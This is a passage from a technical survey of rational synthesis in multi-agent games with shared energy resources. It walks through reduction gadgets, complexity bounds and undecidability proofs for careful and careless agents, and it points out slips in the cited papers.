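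Fearnley and Jurdziński used these small counters to solve subset-sum games. In these games, for n rounds, an attacker and a defender take turns choosing one of two numbers. The defender wins if the chosen numbers add up to a target T. Deciding whether the defender has a winning strategy is PSPACE-complete.

The automaton checks a defender's strategy against every sequence of choices the attacker could make. With two rounds, the attacker chooses between A₁ and B₁ and later between A₂ and B₂, which gives four sequences.

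| Pass | Attacker's choices | Defender's choice in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A₁, then A₂ | free |
| 2 | A₁, then B₂ | same as in pass 1 |
| 3 | B₁, then A₂ | free |
| 4 | B₁, then B₂ | same as in pass 3 |

In passes 1 and 2 the defender has seen the same opening choice, so it must give the same answer. One small counter adds up the chosen numbers, and a guard checks that the total is T at the end of each pass. Other small counters record how often each option came up, and guards on them enforce the pattern in the table. With n rounds there are 2ⁿ passes, but the automaton needs only polynomially many locations because it uses the same ones on every pass.

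The proof depends on the upper limit. If the counter can grow without limit, reachability is only NP-complete. The cooperative synthesis problem with parity goals is likewise NP-complete for careless agents, who only have to respect a lower bound, but PSPACE-complete for careful ones.

### A gadget that tests a guard

The reduction turns an automaton into a game between two agents. Agent 1, the controller, owns every location of the automaton and chooses which transition to take. Agent 2 checks the guards. The game has two end states, G1 and G2, where the token loops forever without consuming any resources. The controller wants to reach G1 and agent 2 wants to reach G2.

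A transition from location l to location l′ adds p to the counter (p may be negative) and has the guard d₁ ≤ x ≤ d₂. The game replaces it with four edges and two new states, u and v, which both belong to agent 2.

| Edge | Change in level | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| l → u | 0 | the controller picks this transition |
| u → G2 | −(d₂ + 1) | agent 2 can leave if x is too high |
| u → v | −d₁ | the level drops below zero if x is too low |
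| v → l′ | d₁ + p | this restores the d₁ units and changes the counter |

The resource level plays the part of the counter, so the token arrives at u with level x.

The exit to G2 tests the upper bound. If x is at least d₂ + 1, agent 2 can leave without taking the level below zero, so it deviates and the controller's plan is not an equilibrium. If x is d₂ or less, leaving would take the level below zero, and a careful agent gains nothing from that.

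The move to v tests the lower bound. If x is smaller than d₁, this move takes the level below zero, and the play violates the energy condition. If x is at least d₁, the token reaches l′ with level x + p, as in the automaton.

Suppose the guard is 3 ≤ x ≤ 5 and the transition subtracts 2. Then the exit to G2 uses six units, the move to v uses three, and the move to l′ produces one.

| Level at l | Level if agent 2 exits | Level at v | Level at l′ | Outcome |
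|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −1 | 0 | the play violates the energy condition |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 1 | the token passes |
| 5 | −1 | 2 | 3 | the token passes |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 4 | agent 2 deviates to G2 |

In the first row, the level at l′ would be 0, which is legal, but the play has already failed at v. The detour is there to create the temporary dip at v.

The gadget also has to enforce the automaton's overall bound b. One way is to replace d₂ with min(d₂, b − p), so that no transition can take the counter above b. The energy condition already keeps the counter from going below zero.

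At the target location, the controller can move the token, without using the resource, to a last state that belongs to agent 2. From there, the edge to G1 uses no units and the edge to G2 uses one. If at least one unit is left, agent 2 goes to G2. The token can therefore reach G1 in an equilibrium only if the level is 0.

If the automaton can reach its target with the counter at 0, the controller can follow the same path. There is then never enough of the resource for agent 2 to take an exit, so the play is the outcome of an equilibrium and the controller succeeds. Conversely, every solution ends in G1, where agent 2 fails. This means there was never enough of the resource for agent 2 to take an exit along the way, so every upper bound held. The energy condition ensures that every lower bound held too.

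The costs given here correct some slips in the 2021 paper. The gadget there changes the counter before it tests the guard. It also subtracts d₁ + 1 instead of d₁, so a test for x = 0 could never succeed, because the level would drop to −1. The list of costs also has the exit to G2 producing d₂ + 1 units, although the diagram correctly shows it using them. If the exit produced units, agent 2 would always have enough to take it. The theorem holds once these costs are fixed.

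### What makes careful agents harder

The reduction needs only two agents with reachability goals, so the problem is PSPACE-hard even for two careful agents with binary costs. With a fixed number of agents and no resource, the reachability problem is only PTIME-complete.

The same game works for Büchi goals, because a token that reaches G1 or G2 stays there forever. For these goals, careful agents raise the complexity from PTIME-complete to PSPACE-complete. In 2022, Condurache and colleagues extended the gadget to two resources to prove undecidability.

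### Small numbers make the problem easier

The reduction's counter has to hold many small counters at once, so the bound b is exponentially large, and the description of the game stays short only if its numbers are written in binary. Condurache and colleagues showed that the careful problem with parity goals is in NP when costs are written in unary.

The proof first splits every edge into steps of one unit. An edge that uses five units becomes five edges that use one unit each, joined by new states that belong to the same agent. This makes the arena only polynomially larger if the amounts are written in unary, but could make it exponentially larger if they are written in binary.

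In the new arena W is 1, so every finite credit is less than the number of states. A certificate can therefore list the credits with proof that they are correct. For each failing agent and each state, it gives the claimed credit w, a strategy with which the agent wins from level w, and a positional strategy with which the coalition defeats the agent from level w − 1. (The published checks mistakenly swap these two levels.) The agent's strategy needs only polynomial memory, so an algorithm can check the certificate in polynomial time.

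The certificate must also contain the play. Condurache and colleagues adapted a result of Demri and Gascon to show that if a solution exists, there is one made up of a finite path followed by a cycle that repeats forever. For a one-counter automaton with m states and k parity goals, the path and cycle together have at most 2(m³ + (k + 2)m²) steps.

- If the automaton tests the counter for zero infinitely often, there is also a suitable run on which the counter never exceeds 2(m² + km). The run then has only polynomially many combinations of location and counter value to go through.
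- If the zero tests eventually stop, the counter can stay at or below m² until the last test. After that the automaton can repeat a cycle that contains no tests.

To apply this result, the paper turns each upper bound into zero tests. At a state where some failing agent has credit w, the automaton checks that the level is below w by counting down to zero in fewer than w steps and then counting back up. This multiplies the number of locations by at most a polynomial factor. The paper only outlines the proof that such short plays exist, for lack of space.

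For parity goals the problem is NP-complete, and it is NP-hard even if every cost is zero. For Büchi goals the paper shows only that the problem is in NP.

| Goals | Careless agents, binary costs | Careful agents, binary costs | Careful agents, unary costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | PTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | in NP |
| Parity | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

When all costs are small whole numbers, careful agents with parity goals are therefore no harder to analyze, in terms of complexity class, than agents without any resource. The extra difficulty appears only when some costs are very large.

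### Goals in temporal logic

An algorithm for LTL goals first translates them into parity goals on an arena of doubly exponential size. Running the polynomial-space procedure on this arena takes doubly exponential space, which is the bound given in *Careful rational synthesis in games with multiple common resources* (Condurache, Dima and colleagues, 2022). The 2021 paper gives the weaker bound of triply exponential time, because an algorithm with that much memory may run for that long. The lower bound of 2EXPTIME comes from plain reactive synthesis.

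The procedure for unary costs implies a better upper bound, although this bound does not appear in the papers. Splitting edges into single units multiplies the size of the arena by at most an exponential factor, so the translated arena, which is already doubly exponential, stays doubly exponential. A certificate for the game on this arena also has doubly exponential length, and an algorithm can check it in doubly exponential time. The upper bound now differs from the lower bound only because the procedure has to guess the certificate.

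Condurache and colleagues proved in 2023 that the non-cooperative problem with one shared resource and LTL goals is 2EXPTIME-complete. Their result covers only careless agents, and they explicitly leave careful ones aside.

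## A controller that must hold against every equilibrium

In 2023, Condurache and colleagues published a method for deciding whether the controller has a strategy that succeeds in every equilibrium that includes that strategy. The method works when the agents share one resource and all except the controller are careless.

### When such a controller exists

Two small games from their paper show what the controller can and can't do. In the draining game, the controller's only move is to take the token from a to b. Agent 2 owns b and can either loop there, which uses one unit, or move to an end state E, which uses none. Both agents want to reach E.

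The cooperative problem has a solution here, because agent 2 can go straight to E. But agent 2 is careless, so it is equally satisfied if it loops five times first. That play is also an equilibrium, and it takes the level to −5. The controller has no choices to make, so it cannot prevent this, and the non-cooperative problem has no solution.

In the filling game, the loop at b produces one unit. The token moves from b to c, which belongs to the controller. The controller can loop at c without using any units, or move to E, which uses one unit. Agent 2 could bring the token to c with an empty store, so no controller strategy succeeds against every possible behavior. However, the controller can succeed against every equilibrium by moving from c to E if the store holds at least one unit and looping at c forever otherwise.

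| What agent 2 does at b | What follows | Is it an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| leaves at once | the controller loops at c forever | no, agent 2 gains by looping once before it leaves |
| loops once or more, then leaves | the controller goes to E | yes, and both agents succeed |
| loops forever | the token never reaches c | no, agent 2 gains by leaving |

This works because the controller does not move on from c when the store is empty. If the controller always went to E, agent 2 could leave b at once and succeed, and the level would fall to −1 in an equilibrium.

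In a third game from the paper, agent 2 adds units to the store by looping at b, and then agent 3 does the same at c. Three moves follow, each using one unit. The second reaches agent 2's target and the third reaches agent 3's. The controller owns the states after c and moves on only if a unit is left. Everyone succeeds if the agents loop at least three times in total. With fewer loops, some agent misses its target and could reach it by looping more.

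In the only other kind of equilibrium, both agents plan to loop forever. Neither can reach its target by changing its strategy alone, because if agent 2 leaves b, the token passes to agent 3, which never releases it. A controller whose objective concerns only the resource succeeds here too. If it also had to reach agent 3's target, every strategy would fail because of this deadlock.

### Why the earlier method fails

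In the cooperative problem, the controller joins the coalition that punishes a deviating agent. Here the controller follows a strategy fixed in advance, even after a deviation, so only the other agents can adapt to punish the deviator.

*The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games* (Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard, 2017) gives the resulting test. A controller strategy works exactly when every play possible under it either meets the controller's requirements or contains a missed chance. A missed chance is a point where some agent who ends up failing could have switched to a strategy that wins against all the other agents while the controller keeps to its own. If a play contains no missed chance, the other agents can punish every deviation from it, so some equilibrium produces it.

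The cooperative algorithm first computes where each agent can win and then searches for a play. That order is impossible here because where an agent can win depends on the controller strategy, which is not yet known. In the filling game, agent 2 can win from b only because the controller will go to E when the store contains a unit. The algorithm in the 2023 paper therefore searches for the strategy while computing where each agent can win, by turning the problem into a game between two opponents.

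### The negotiation game

Constructor tries to show that a working controller exists, and Spoiler tries to show that none does. They move a token around the original arena and keep two lists of agents, both initially empty. List A contains agents who deviated on Constructor's advice, and list M contains agents whom Constructor advised to deviate but who did not. The rules depend on who owns the current state.

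- **The controller:** Constructor chooses the move.
- **An agent on neither list:** Constructor may name a move, claiming that the agent can win by making it. Spoiler then moves as it likes. If it makes the named move, the agent joins A, and if it makes a different one, the agent joins M. If Constructor names nothing, the lists stay the same.
- **An agent on A:** Constructor names the next move of the winning strategy. If Spoiler makes another move, the agent goes from A to M.
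- **An agent on M:** Spoiler chooses the move, and the agent stays on M.

Each agent changes lists at most twice, so the lists eventually settle. Let C be the condition that every agent who stays on A meets its goal, and let F be the condition that some agent on M fails its goal. With φ₁ as the controller's goal, Constructor wins when

C ∧ (F ∨ (φ₁ ∧ energy)).

C punishes false claims. The rest allows the controller to fail only on plays that some agent had a reason to leave.

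In the filling game, Constructor names the loop when the token first reaches b. If Spoiler moves to c instead, agent 2 joins M, the controller loops at c forever, and agent 2 fails, so F holds. If Spoiler takes the loop, Constructor next names the move to c and then goes to E. In the draining game, Spoiler loops once and then goes to E. Agent 2 has met its goal, so F is false, and the energy condition has also failed.

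If Constructor has a winning strategy, the controller copies its moves. On any play where the controller fails, F must hold, so some agent on M failed its goal. If that agent had taken the advice and kept following it, it would have stayed on A, and C guarantees it would have met its goal whatever the others did. The agent therefore gains by deviating, so the play is not the outcome of an equilibrium.

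Now suppose some controller strategy works. Constructor follows it and names a move whenever the agent whose turn it is can win from there. Agents who take the advice succeed. If the controller fails on a play, some agent missed a chance to win during that play, and that agent is on M.

In the published game, Spoiler moves first and Constructor answers by naming an alternative. The same side wins in either order, but when Spoiler moves first, Constructor could make the controller respond differently to the same move depending on whether Spoiler chose it freely or on advice. A real controller sees only the move, so having Constructor go first removes this problem.

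### One energy condition and two parity conditions

Define P₁ as C ∧ F and P₂ as C ∧ (F ∨ φ₁). Constructor's winning condition is then the same as

(energy ∨ P₁) ∧ P₂.

If the energy condition holds, only P₂ is left to check. If it fails, Constructor needs P₁, which implies P₂.

Both are LTL formulas of polynomial length, once the formulas can refer to the two lists. A standard translation turns each into a parity condition on a larger arena. (The 2023 paper exchanges the two lists in its formulas, and when it adds a goal for the controller, it pairs the energy condition with the wrong formula. The definitions here correct both slips.)

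### Replacing a region with safe loops

An algorithm already exists for energy parity games, in which a player must satisfy both one parity condition and the energy condition. Here, satisfying the energy condition is only one of two ways to win, so the "or" has to be removed before that algorithm can be used.

Let X be the set of states from which Constructor can guarantee both P₁ and P₂ if it ignores the resource. Once the token is in X, Constructor can win no matter how low the resource level falls. In the filling game, c belongs to X if agent 2 is on M, because the controller can keep the token there forever.

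Outside X, a winning strategy must keep the level at zero or above. If the level drops below zero at some state s, the energy condition has failed permanently, so from s onward the strategy has to guarantee P₁ and P₂ on every continuation. Parity conditions don't depend on how a play begins, so the strategy would also guarantee them in a game that starts at s, which means s is in X.

The construction therefore replaces the outgoing edges of each state in X with a single loop that leaves the energy level unchanged, and gives the state the parity number 0. In the new arena, Constructor must satisfy both the energy condition and P₂, so the objective no longer contains an "or". A winning strategy for the original game also wins here, since it maintains the energy condition until the token reaches X and wins automatically after that. Conversely, to win the original game, Constructor plays the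 new game's strategy and, if the token enters X, switches to the strategy that guarantees P₁ and P₂.

Edges into X must not consume any resource either, but the paper's definition omits this requirement. Suppose the level is 0 and the only edge into X uses one unit. Constructor wins the original game by taking that edge, but would lose the new game if the edge still used that unit.

What remains is an energy parity game, and Constructor wins it exactly when its credit at the starting state is 0.

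### Why the answer is 2EXPTIME

The translation from LTL produces an arena with up to about 2^(2ᵐ) states and parity conditions with up to about 2ᵐ priorities, where m is polynomial in the length of the input. The algorithm for energy parity games takes time roughly equal to the number of states raised to the number of priorities. This is (2^(2ᵐ))^(2ᵐ) = 2^(2²ᵐ), which is still doubly exponential. Writing costs in binary adds only an exponential factor, so the problem is in 2EXPTIME.

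The matching lower bound is by reduction from ordinary reactive synthesis. The reduction sets every cost to zero and gives the single other agent a goal that every play meets. Every strategy of that agent is then rational, so the controller must succeed against all of them.

The problem is just as hard for a controller whose only goal is to protect the resource. Take a synthesis problem with formula φ and let agent 3, whose goal is always met, play the environment. Agent 2 wants φ and chooses at the start whether to let the synthesis game begin or to take an exit that uses one unit and leads to a dead end where φ fails. If the controller can guarantee φ, agent 2 always gains by letting the game begin, so no equilibrium uses the exit. Otherwise, for every controller strategy, agent 3 has a reply that makes φ fail, so taking the exit is an equilibrium.

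The 2023 paper also places the general class of games with condition (energy ∨ P₁) ∧ P₂ in both NP and coNP, measured by the size of the arena, but this overlooks the computation needed to find X. Games with two parity conditions are coNP-complete, according to *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026). Any such game becomes one of this class if its first edge uses a unit that the store doesn't have, so the class can be in NP only if NP equals coNP. The 2EXPTIME result still holds, because P₁ implies P₂ in the games it uses, and X is the set of states where Constructor wins an ordinary parity game for P₁.

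For simpler goals, having to succeed in every equilibrium does raise the complexity. Without a resource, the non-cooperative problem is PSPACE-complete for Büchi goals, while the cooperative one takes polynomial time. The upper bound in the 2017 paper relies on how rarely the lists change, which lets the opponents stop at the first repeated position, after polynomially many moves. For parity goals, Brice gives a lower bound of PSPACE and an upper bound of exponential time. Condurache and colleagues left parity goals with a resource to future work, but their reductions already give an exponential-time upper bound, because the arena is only exponentially large.

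### Careful agents and several resources

Condurache and colleagues described the careful case as ongoing work in 2019, and the 2023 paper lists the case of several resources as a next step. Neither question seems to have a published answer, but the negotiation game and some older theorems are enough to determine which versions are decidable. The arguments below are sketches.

Careful agents can make the controller's task easier or harder. In the draining game, a careful agent 2 fails if it loops, so it goes straight to E and the controller succeeds.

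In another game, agent 3 starts and chooses between an end state Z, which satisfies the controller and agent 3, and a state s owned by agent 2. At s, agent 2 can go to E3 without spending anything, which satisfies only agent 3, or spend one unit to reach E2, which satisfies only agent 2. If the agents are careless, every equilibrium ends at Z because agent 2 would always choose E2 over E3, so agent 3 stays away from s. A careful agent 2 can't spend the unit needed to reach E2, so the play through s to E3 is an equilibrium and the controller fails.

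With one resource and careful agents, the problem is still decidable. All the agents fail together as soon as the level drops below zero. Constructor then wins if A is empty and M is not, since an agent on A can no longer succeed and every agent on M has failed. Otherwise it loses. If the level never drops below zero, P₂ determines the winner. This is a parity game with one counter, a special case of the parity games with a stack that Igor Walukiewicz proved decidable in 1996.

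With several resources and careless agents, the argument about X still works, because it relies only on the energy condition failing permanently once any level is negative. The result is an energy parity game with several resources. Parosh Abdulla and colleagues showed in 2013 that an algorithm can compute the starting levels from which such a game can be won.

With two shared resources and careful agents, the problem is undecidable. The proof is a reduction from the cooperative version, which Condurache and colleagues proved undecidable for two agents in 2022. The reduction adds a starting state where agent 1, the old controller, either enters the old game or moves at no cost to a safe end state that satisfies agent 1's goal. It also adds a new controller, who owns no state and whose goal is for the token to reach the safe end state. In an equilibrium, agent 1 enters the old game only if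 it achieves its goal there, so the equilibria in which the new controller fails are exactly the solutions to the old cooperative problem.

Brice uses the same device, a controller who owns no state, for games in which each agent has its own store. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) proves that in those games no algorithm can even check whether a given controller succeeds in every equilibrium.

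## Two shared resources: the undecidability proof

In 2022, Condurache and colleagues proved that the cooperative problem for careful agents becomes undecidable with two shared resources, even if there are only two agents and each has only the goal of reaching an end state. Their proof turns any two-counter program into a game in which the two resource levels act as the program's counters.

### A game in which two resources conflict

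The 2022 paper first solves a small game by hand. Agents 1, 2 and 3 own states a, b and c, and agent 1 is the controller. The end state E12 satisfies agents 1 and 2, E23 satisfies agents 2 and 3, and E2 satisfies only agent 2.

| Edge | Owner | Change in the two levels |
|---|---|---|
| a → a | agent 1 | (+2, +1) |
| a → b | agent 1 | (0, −1) |
| b → E2 | agent 2 | (0, −2) |
| b → c | agent 2 | (−2, −1) |
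| c → c | agent 3 | (+1, −2) |
| c → E23 | agent 3 | (−3, 0) |
| c → E12 | agent 3 | (−1, −1) |

If the controller loops k times at a, the token reaches c with levels (2k − 2, k − 2). The move to E12 uses one unit of the second resource, so k must be at least 3. The first level at c is then at least 4, and agent 3 needs only 3 units of the first resource to reach E23. Agent 3 always deviates, so the game has no solution.

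In the earlier game with one resource, the controller could stop charging at exactly the right level, but here it has too much of the first resource by the time it has enough of the second.

### From programs to automata with guards

A two-counter automaton works like the bounded one-counter automata in the proof of PSPACE-hardness, but it has two counters, x and y, and no overall bound on their values. Each transition has a guard d₁ ≤ x ≤ d₂ and d₃ ≤ y ≤ d₄, where the lower bounds are never negative and either upper bound may be missing. Several transitions can leave the same location, and the automaton may take any whose guard holds. The reachability problem is again to decide whether, starting with both counters at 0, the automaton can reach a given target location with both at 0 again.

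The 2022 paper says this problem is easy to prove undecidable using two-counter programs, but omits the details. One way to translate a program is as follows.

- A line that adds 1 to a counter becomes a single transition without upper bounds.
- A line that tests x becomes two transitions. One has the guard x = 0 and changes nothing. The other has the guard x ≥ 1 and subtracts 1 from x. Tests of y work the same way.
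- Halting becomes a location H, which is the target. A program can halt with units left in its counters, so H has one loop that subtracts 1 from x if x ≥ 1, and another that does the same for y.

As Brice notes, a two-counter program has exactly one run. The guards force the automaton to follow it, because the counter satisfies exactly one of the two guards at every test. The automaton can therefore reach H exactly when the program halts, and it can then empty both counters.

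### The game

As in the one-resource game, agent 1 is the controller, which owns every location and chooses the transitions, and agent 2 checks the guards. The two resource levels are the counters.

There are three end states. The controller wants to reach G1, and agent 2 wants to reach either Gx or Gy. Agent 2 needs two end states because the two exits use different resources and an arena has at most one edge between any two states.

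Take a transition from location l to location l′ that adds p to x and q to y. The game replaces it with two new states, u and v, which belong to agent 2, and these edges:

| Edge | Change in (x, y) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| l → u | (0, 0) | the controller picks this transition |
| u → Gx | (−(d₂ + 1), 0) | agent 2 can leave if x is too high |
| u → Gy | (0, −(d₄ + 1)) | agent 2 can leave if y is too high |
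| u → v | (−d₁, −d₃) | a level drops below zero if x or y is too low |
| v → l′ | (d₁ + p, d₃ + q) | this restores the units and changes the counters |

If a counter has no upper bound, the game has no corresponding exit. If neither counter has an upper bound, agent 2 can only move from u to v.

This gadget extends the single-counter test from the PSPACE-hardness proof. The exits are separate edges, so agent 2 can leave if either counter is too high. The move to v tests both lower bounds at once, because a play fails if either level drops below zero.

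Suppose a transition has the guard 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 and y = 0, subtracts 1 from x and adds 2 to y. The exit to Gx uses four units of x, the exit to Gy uses one unit of y, and the move to v uses one unit of x.

| Levels at u | After exit to Gx | After exit to Gy | Levels at v | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) | the token passes and arrives with (1, 2) |
| (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, −1) | (3, 0) | agent 2 deviates to Gx |
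| (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | agent 2 deviates to Gy |
| (0, 0) | (−4, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | the play violates the energy condition |

The last gadget checks that both counters are zero at the end. The controller can move the token from H to a state f, which belongs to agent 2, without using any resources. From f, agent 2 can move to G1 without using any resources, to Gx by using one unit of x, or to Gy by using one unit of y. If any x or y is left, agent 2 can use it to reach its goal.

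### The game has a solution exactly when the program halts

Suppose the program halts, so the automaton can reach H and empty both counters there. The controller picks the same transitions in the game. Agent 2 always moves from u to v, and from f to G1 at the end.

This play satisfies the controller because it ends in G1. It also satisfies the energy condition. The guards hold at every transition, so the levels at u are at least d₁ and d₃, and the move to v leaves both at zero or above. The next move sets them to the automaton's new counter values, which are never negative.

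Agent 2 fails on this play, so it must have no profitable deviation. It has a real choice only at f and at the states u that have an exit. At u, the exit to Gx uses d₂ + 1 units, but x is at most d₂. The exit to Gy uses d₄ + 1 units, but y is at most d₄. At f both levels are 0, and each exit uses one unit. Every exit would therefore take a level below zero, and a careful agent gains nothing from that. So the profile is an equilibrium. (This part of the published proof swaps the names of u and v in one line, which doesn't affect the argument.)

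In the general construction of equilibria, the other agents punish any agent who deviates. This equilibrium doesn't depend on such threats, because every deviation by agent 2 leads straight to an end state, where nobody can punish it.

Now suppose the game has a solution. Its play reaches G1, never takes a level below zero, and is the outcome of an equilibrium. Only f has an edge to G1, so the token passes through H and then f. Agent 2 fails because the play ends in G1.

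The levels at f must both be 0. Otherwise agent 2 could spend a unit on one of the exits and succeed. The levels don't change between H and f, so they were also 0 at H.

Every upper bound holds along the way. If x were greater than d₂ at some state u, agent 2 could move to Gx without the level falling below zero, and the profile would not be an equilibrium. The same argument applies to y and Gy. Every lower bound also holds, because otherwise the move to v would take a level below zero.

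Removing the states u, v and f from the play therefore leaves a valid run of the automaton that reaches H with both counters at 0, so the program halts. An algorithm that decided whether these games have solutions would decide whether programs halt, and no such algorithm exists.

### A program that halts

In the four-line program that introduced two-counter machines earlier, lines 1 and 2 put 2 into x, and lines 3 and 4 move the units to y one at a time until x is zero.

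Its automaton has five locations, 1 to 4 and H, and seven transitions. Two of the transitions come from the test in line 3, and two are the loops at H that empty the counters. The game has 23 states: the five locations, two states u and v for each transition, f, and the three end states.

In the honest play, the controller follows the program, then empties y at H. Each row of the table covers three moves.

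| Transition the controller picks | Levels at u | Levels at v | Levels on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2, add 1 to x | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 → 3, add 1 to x | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 3 → 4, if x ≥ 1, subtract 1 from x | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 4 → 3, add 1 to y | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 3 → 4, if x ≥ 1, subtract 1 from x | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 → 3, add 1 to y | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
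| 3 → H, if x = 0 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| H → H, if y ≥ 1, subtract 1 from y | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| H → H, if y ≥ 1, subtract 1 from y | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The controller then moves the token to f, and agent 2 moves it to G1. The play reaches G1 in 29 moves, and agent 2 has a real choice at only two of them. The first is at the zero test, where the levels are (0, 2). The exit to Gx uses one unit of x, so it would lead to (−1, 2). Agent 2 cannot use the two units of y, because the test of x has no exit to Gy. The second is at f, where the levels are (0, 0) and either exit would take one of them to −1. Agent 2 cannot do better than fail, so the play is the outcome of an equilibrium and the game has a solution.

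Agent 2 gains nothing by moving to G1 either. It could take a level below zero without benefiting, and ruin the play for the controller, but the cooperative problem only requires that agent 2 has no profitable deviation.

### A false claim that x is zero

After the first four transitions, the token is at 3 with levels (1, 1). Suppose the controller now picks the transition to H, whose guard is x = 0, even though x still holds one unit. If agent 2 allows this, the play continues as follows.

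| Transition the controller picks | Levels at u | Levels at v | Levels on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → H, if x = 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| H → H, if x ≥ 1, subtract 1 from x | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| H → H, if y ≥ 1, subtract 1 from y | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The token arrives at f with both levels at 0 and goes on to G1. The play meets the controller's goal, never takes a level below zero and passes the final check, since the controller got rid of the leftover unit at H. But it isn't the outcome of an equilibrium, because in the first row agent 2 is at u with one unit of x, exactly what the exit to Gx uses. Agent 2 can move to Gx, where the levels are (0, 1), and reach its goal.

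The controller can also make the opposite mistake and claim that x is at least 1 when it is 0. In the honest play, this could happen at the last visit to 3, where the levels are (0, 2). The controller then picks the transition to 4, and the move from u to v uses one unit of x, which takes the levels to (−1, 2). This transition has no upper bounds, so agent 2 has no exit, but the play has already violated the energy condition.

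The energy condition therefore enforces the "otherwise" branch of a test, and agent 2's possible deviation enforces the "zero" branch.

In the variant that never halts, line 4 adds to x instead of y, so x is 2 on every visit to line 3. In the game, this changes one edge from (0, +1) to (+1, 0). If the controller follows the program, it runs forever and never reaches G1. If it falsely claims that x is zero, agent 2 can leave, because leaving takes one unit and agent 2 has two. So the game has no solution.

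### What the theorem covers

The theorem rules out a single algorithm for all games with two shared resources, but we may still be able to solve particular games, such as the ones above. For any finite list of games, there is a program that stores the answers. The problem stays undecidable with more agents or resources, because we can extend any two-agent game with agents who own no states and resources that no edge uses.

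The problem is undecidable even when every edge changes each level by −1, 0 or +1, because the translation from programs uses only the guards "equal to 0" and "at least 1". So with two resources, unlike with one, writing the costs in unary doesn't make the problem easier.

For programs, the proof doesn't need the final check or the emptying loops. The controller could move straight from H to G1, since reaching H honestly already means that the program has halted. The paper includes the check and the loops because it starts from automata that must finish with both counters at zero.

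The theorem also implies that no computable function of a game's size can bound the resource levels a solution needs. If there were such a bound, an algorithm could decide whether a solution exists by trying every combination of state and levels up to it. The problem becomes decidable if the stores have fixed capacities.

### Büchi goals

As with one resource, the same game works for Büchi and parity goals. A small change that is not in the paper gives a stronger result for Büchi goals. The change removes f, G1 and the emptying loops, and lets the token loop at H for free. The controller's new goal is to visit locations other than H infinitely often. It can't achieve this at H or in agent 2's end states, and it still can't make a false claim about a counter. So the game has a solution exactly when the program runs forever.

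No algorithm can confirm every case in which a program runs forever, so none can confirm every case in which a game with Büchi goals has a solution. The original game shows that no algorithm can confirm every case in which such a game has no solution. The problem is therefore neither recursively enumerable nor co-recursively enumerable.

### Only careful agents make the problem undecidable

The proof needs agent 2 to be careful. A careless agent 2 would leave at the zero test in the honest play above, because it would still reach Gx even though leaving takes x to −1. The game would then have no solution even though the program halts.

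In a seminar abstract summarizing the results, Dima (2022) introduces both kinds of agents and then states that the problem is undecidable with at least two resources. This is true for careful agents, but the cooperative problem for careless agents remains decidable. The method for one resource still works, except that the play it looks for must keep every resource level at zero or above. Finding such a play amounts to solving a one-agent energy parity game with several resources, which the algorithm of Abdulla et al. (2013) can do.

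Two resources don't make contests between two opponents undecidable either. If one player tries to keep every level at zero or above and the other tries to prevent this, deciding who wins from given starting levels is 2EXPTIME-complete, according to *Fixed-Dimensional Energy Games are in Pseudo-Polynomial Time* (2015). The problem is decidable because a surplus never hurts the player who needs the resource.

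### Why one resource is not enough

With only one resource, the same construction simulates an automaton with one counter. Lipton (2009), in *Minsky Did Theory*, explains why this is too weak to prove undecidability. An algorithm can decide whether a machine with a finite control and one stack accepts at least one input, and a counter is a simple kind of stack.

Storing both counters in a single level as 2ˣ·3ʸ doesn't help. Adding 1 to x would require doubling the level, but an edge can only add a fixed amount, and there is no second level to hold intermediate values.

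Most of the method for one careful resource still works with two. An agent may win from a state with different combinations of the two resources, so it no longer has a single credit there. In the example with the guard 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 and y = 0, agent 2 can leave u with levels (4, 0) or (0, 1), and neither pair is larger. Each state still has only finitely many minimal pairs, and the algorithm of Abdulla and colleagues can compute them. One can then write the formula for equilibrium plays as before, with conditions on both levels.

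The search for a play that satisfies the formula is the step that fails. With two resources, the formula can require either resource's level to be exactly zero at chosen points, which makes this search as hard as the halting problem.

### Why two agents with simple goals suffice

The goals in the proof need no memory or temporal logic, because the resource levels record all the counts. The controller's strategy contains the run of the program, and agent 2's goal need only be to leave.

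One agent can check both counters because it can have a separate exit for each. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (2015), which covers games where agents move simultaneously, uses a similar reduction. It first gives each counter its own checking agent, who gets a chance to win if the agent running the program misreports that counter. The paper then notes that a single agent can replace both checkers.

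The undecidability result needs at least two agents. If the controller is alone, nobody else can deviate, so the equilibrium requirement disappears. The problem is then whether some play meets the controller's goal while keeping both resource levels at zero or above. This can be modelled as a vector addition system with states, a finite graph whose edges add fixed amounts to counters that must never go negative. Such a system cannot test whether a counter is zero, and the question is decidable. The two-agent game can test for zero only because agent 2 would deviate if a unit were left over.

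## When each agent has its own store

Agents may each have their own store of a resource instead of sharing a common pool. For example, delivery robots in the same warehouse each run on their own battery, and firms that trade with one another each have their own bank balance. To model this, each edge of the arena carries one integer for each agent, and each integer changes only that agent's level. An agent succeeds if its own level never falls below zero. It has no other goal, such as moving the token to a particular place or affecting whether other agents run out.

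The question is now whether a game has a Nash equilibrium in which certain agents succeed and certain others fail. A designer might ask this to find out whether a stable pattern of behavior could leave a critical component without power. In 2023, Brice and colleagues showed that no algorithm can answer the question for every game. Brice's thesis gives the full proof.

### Two agents for each counter

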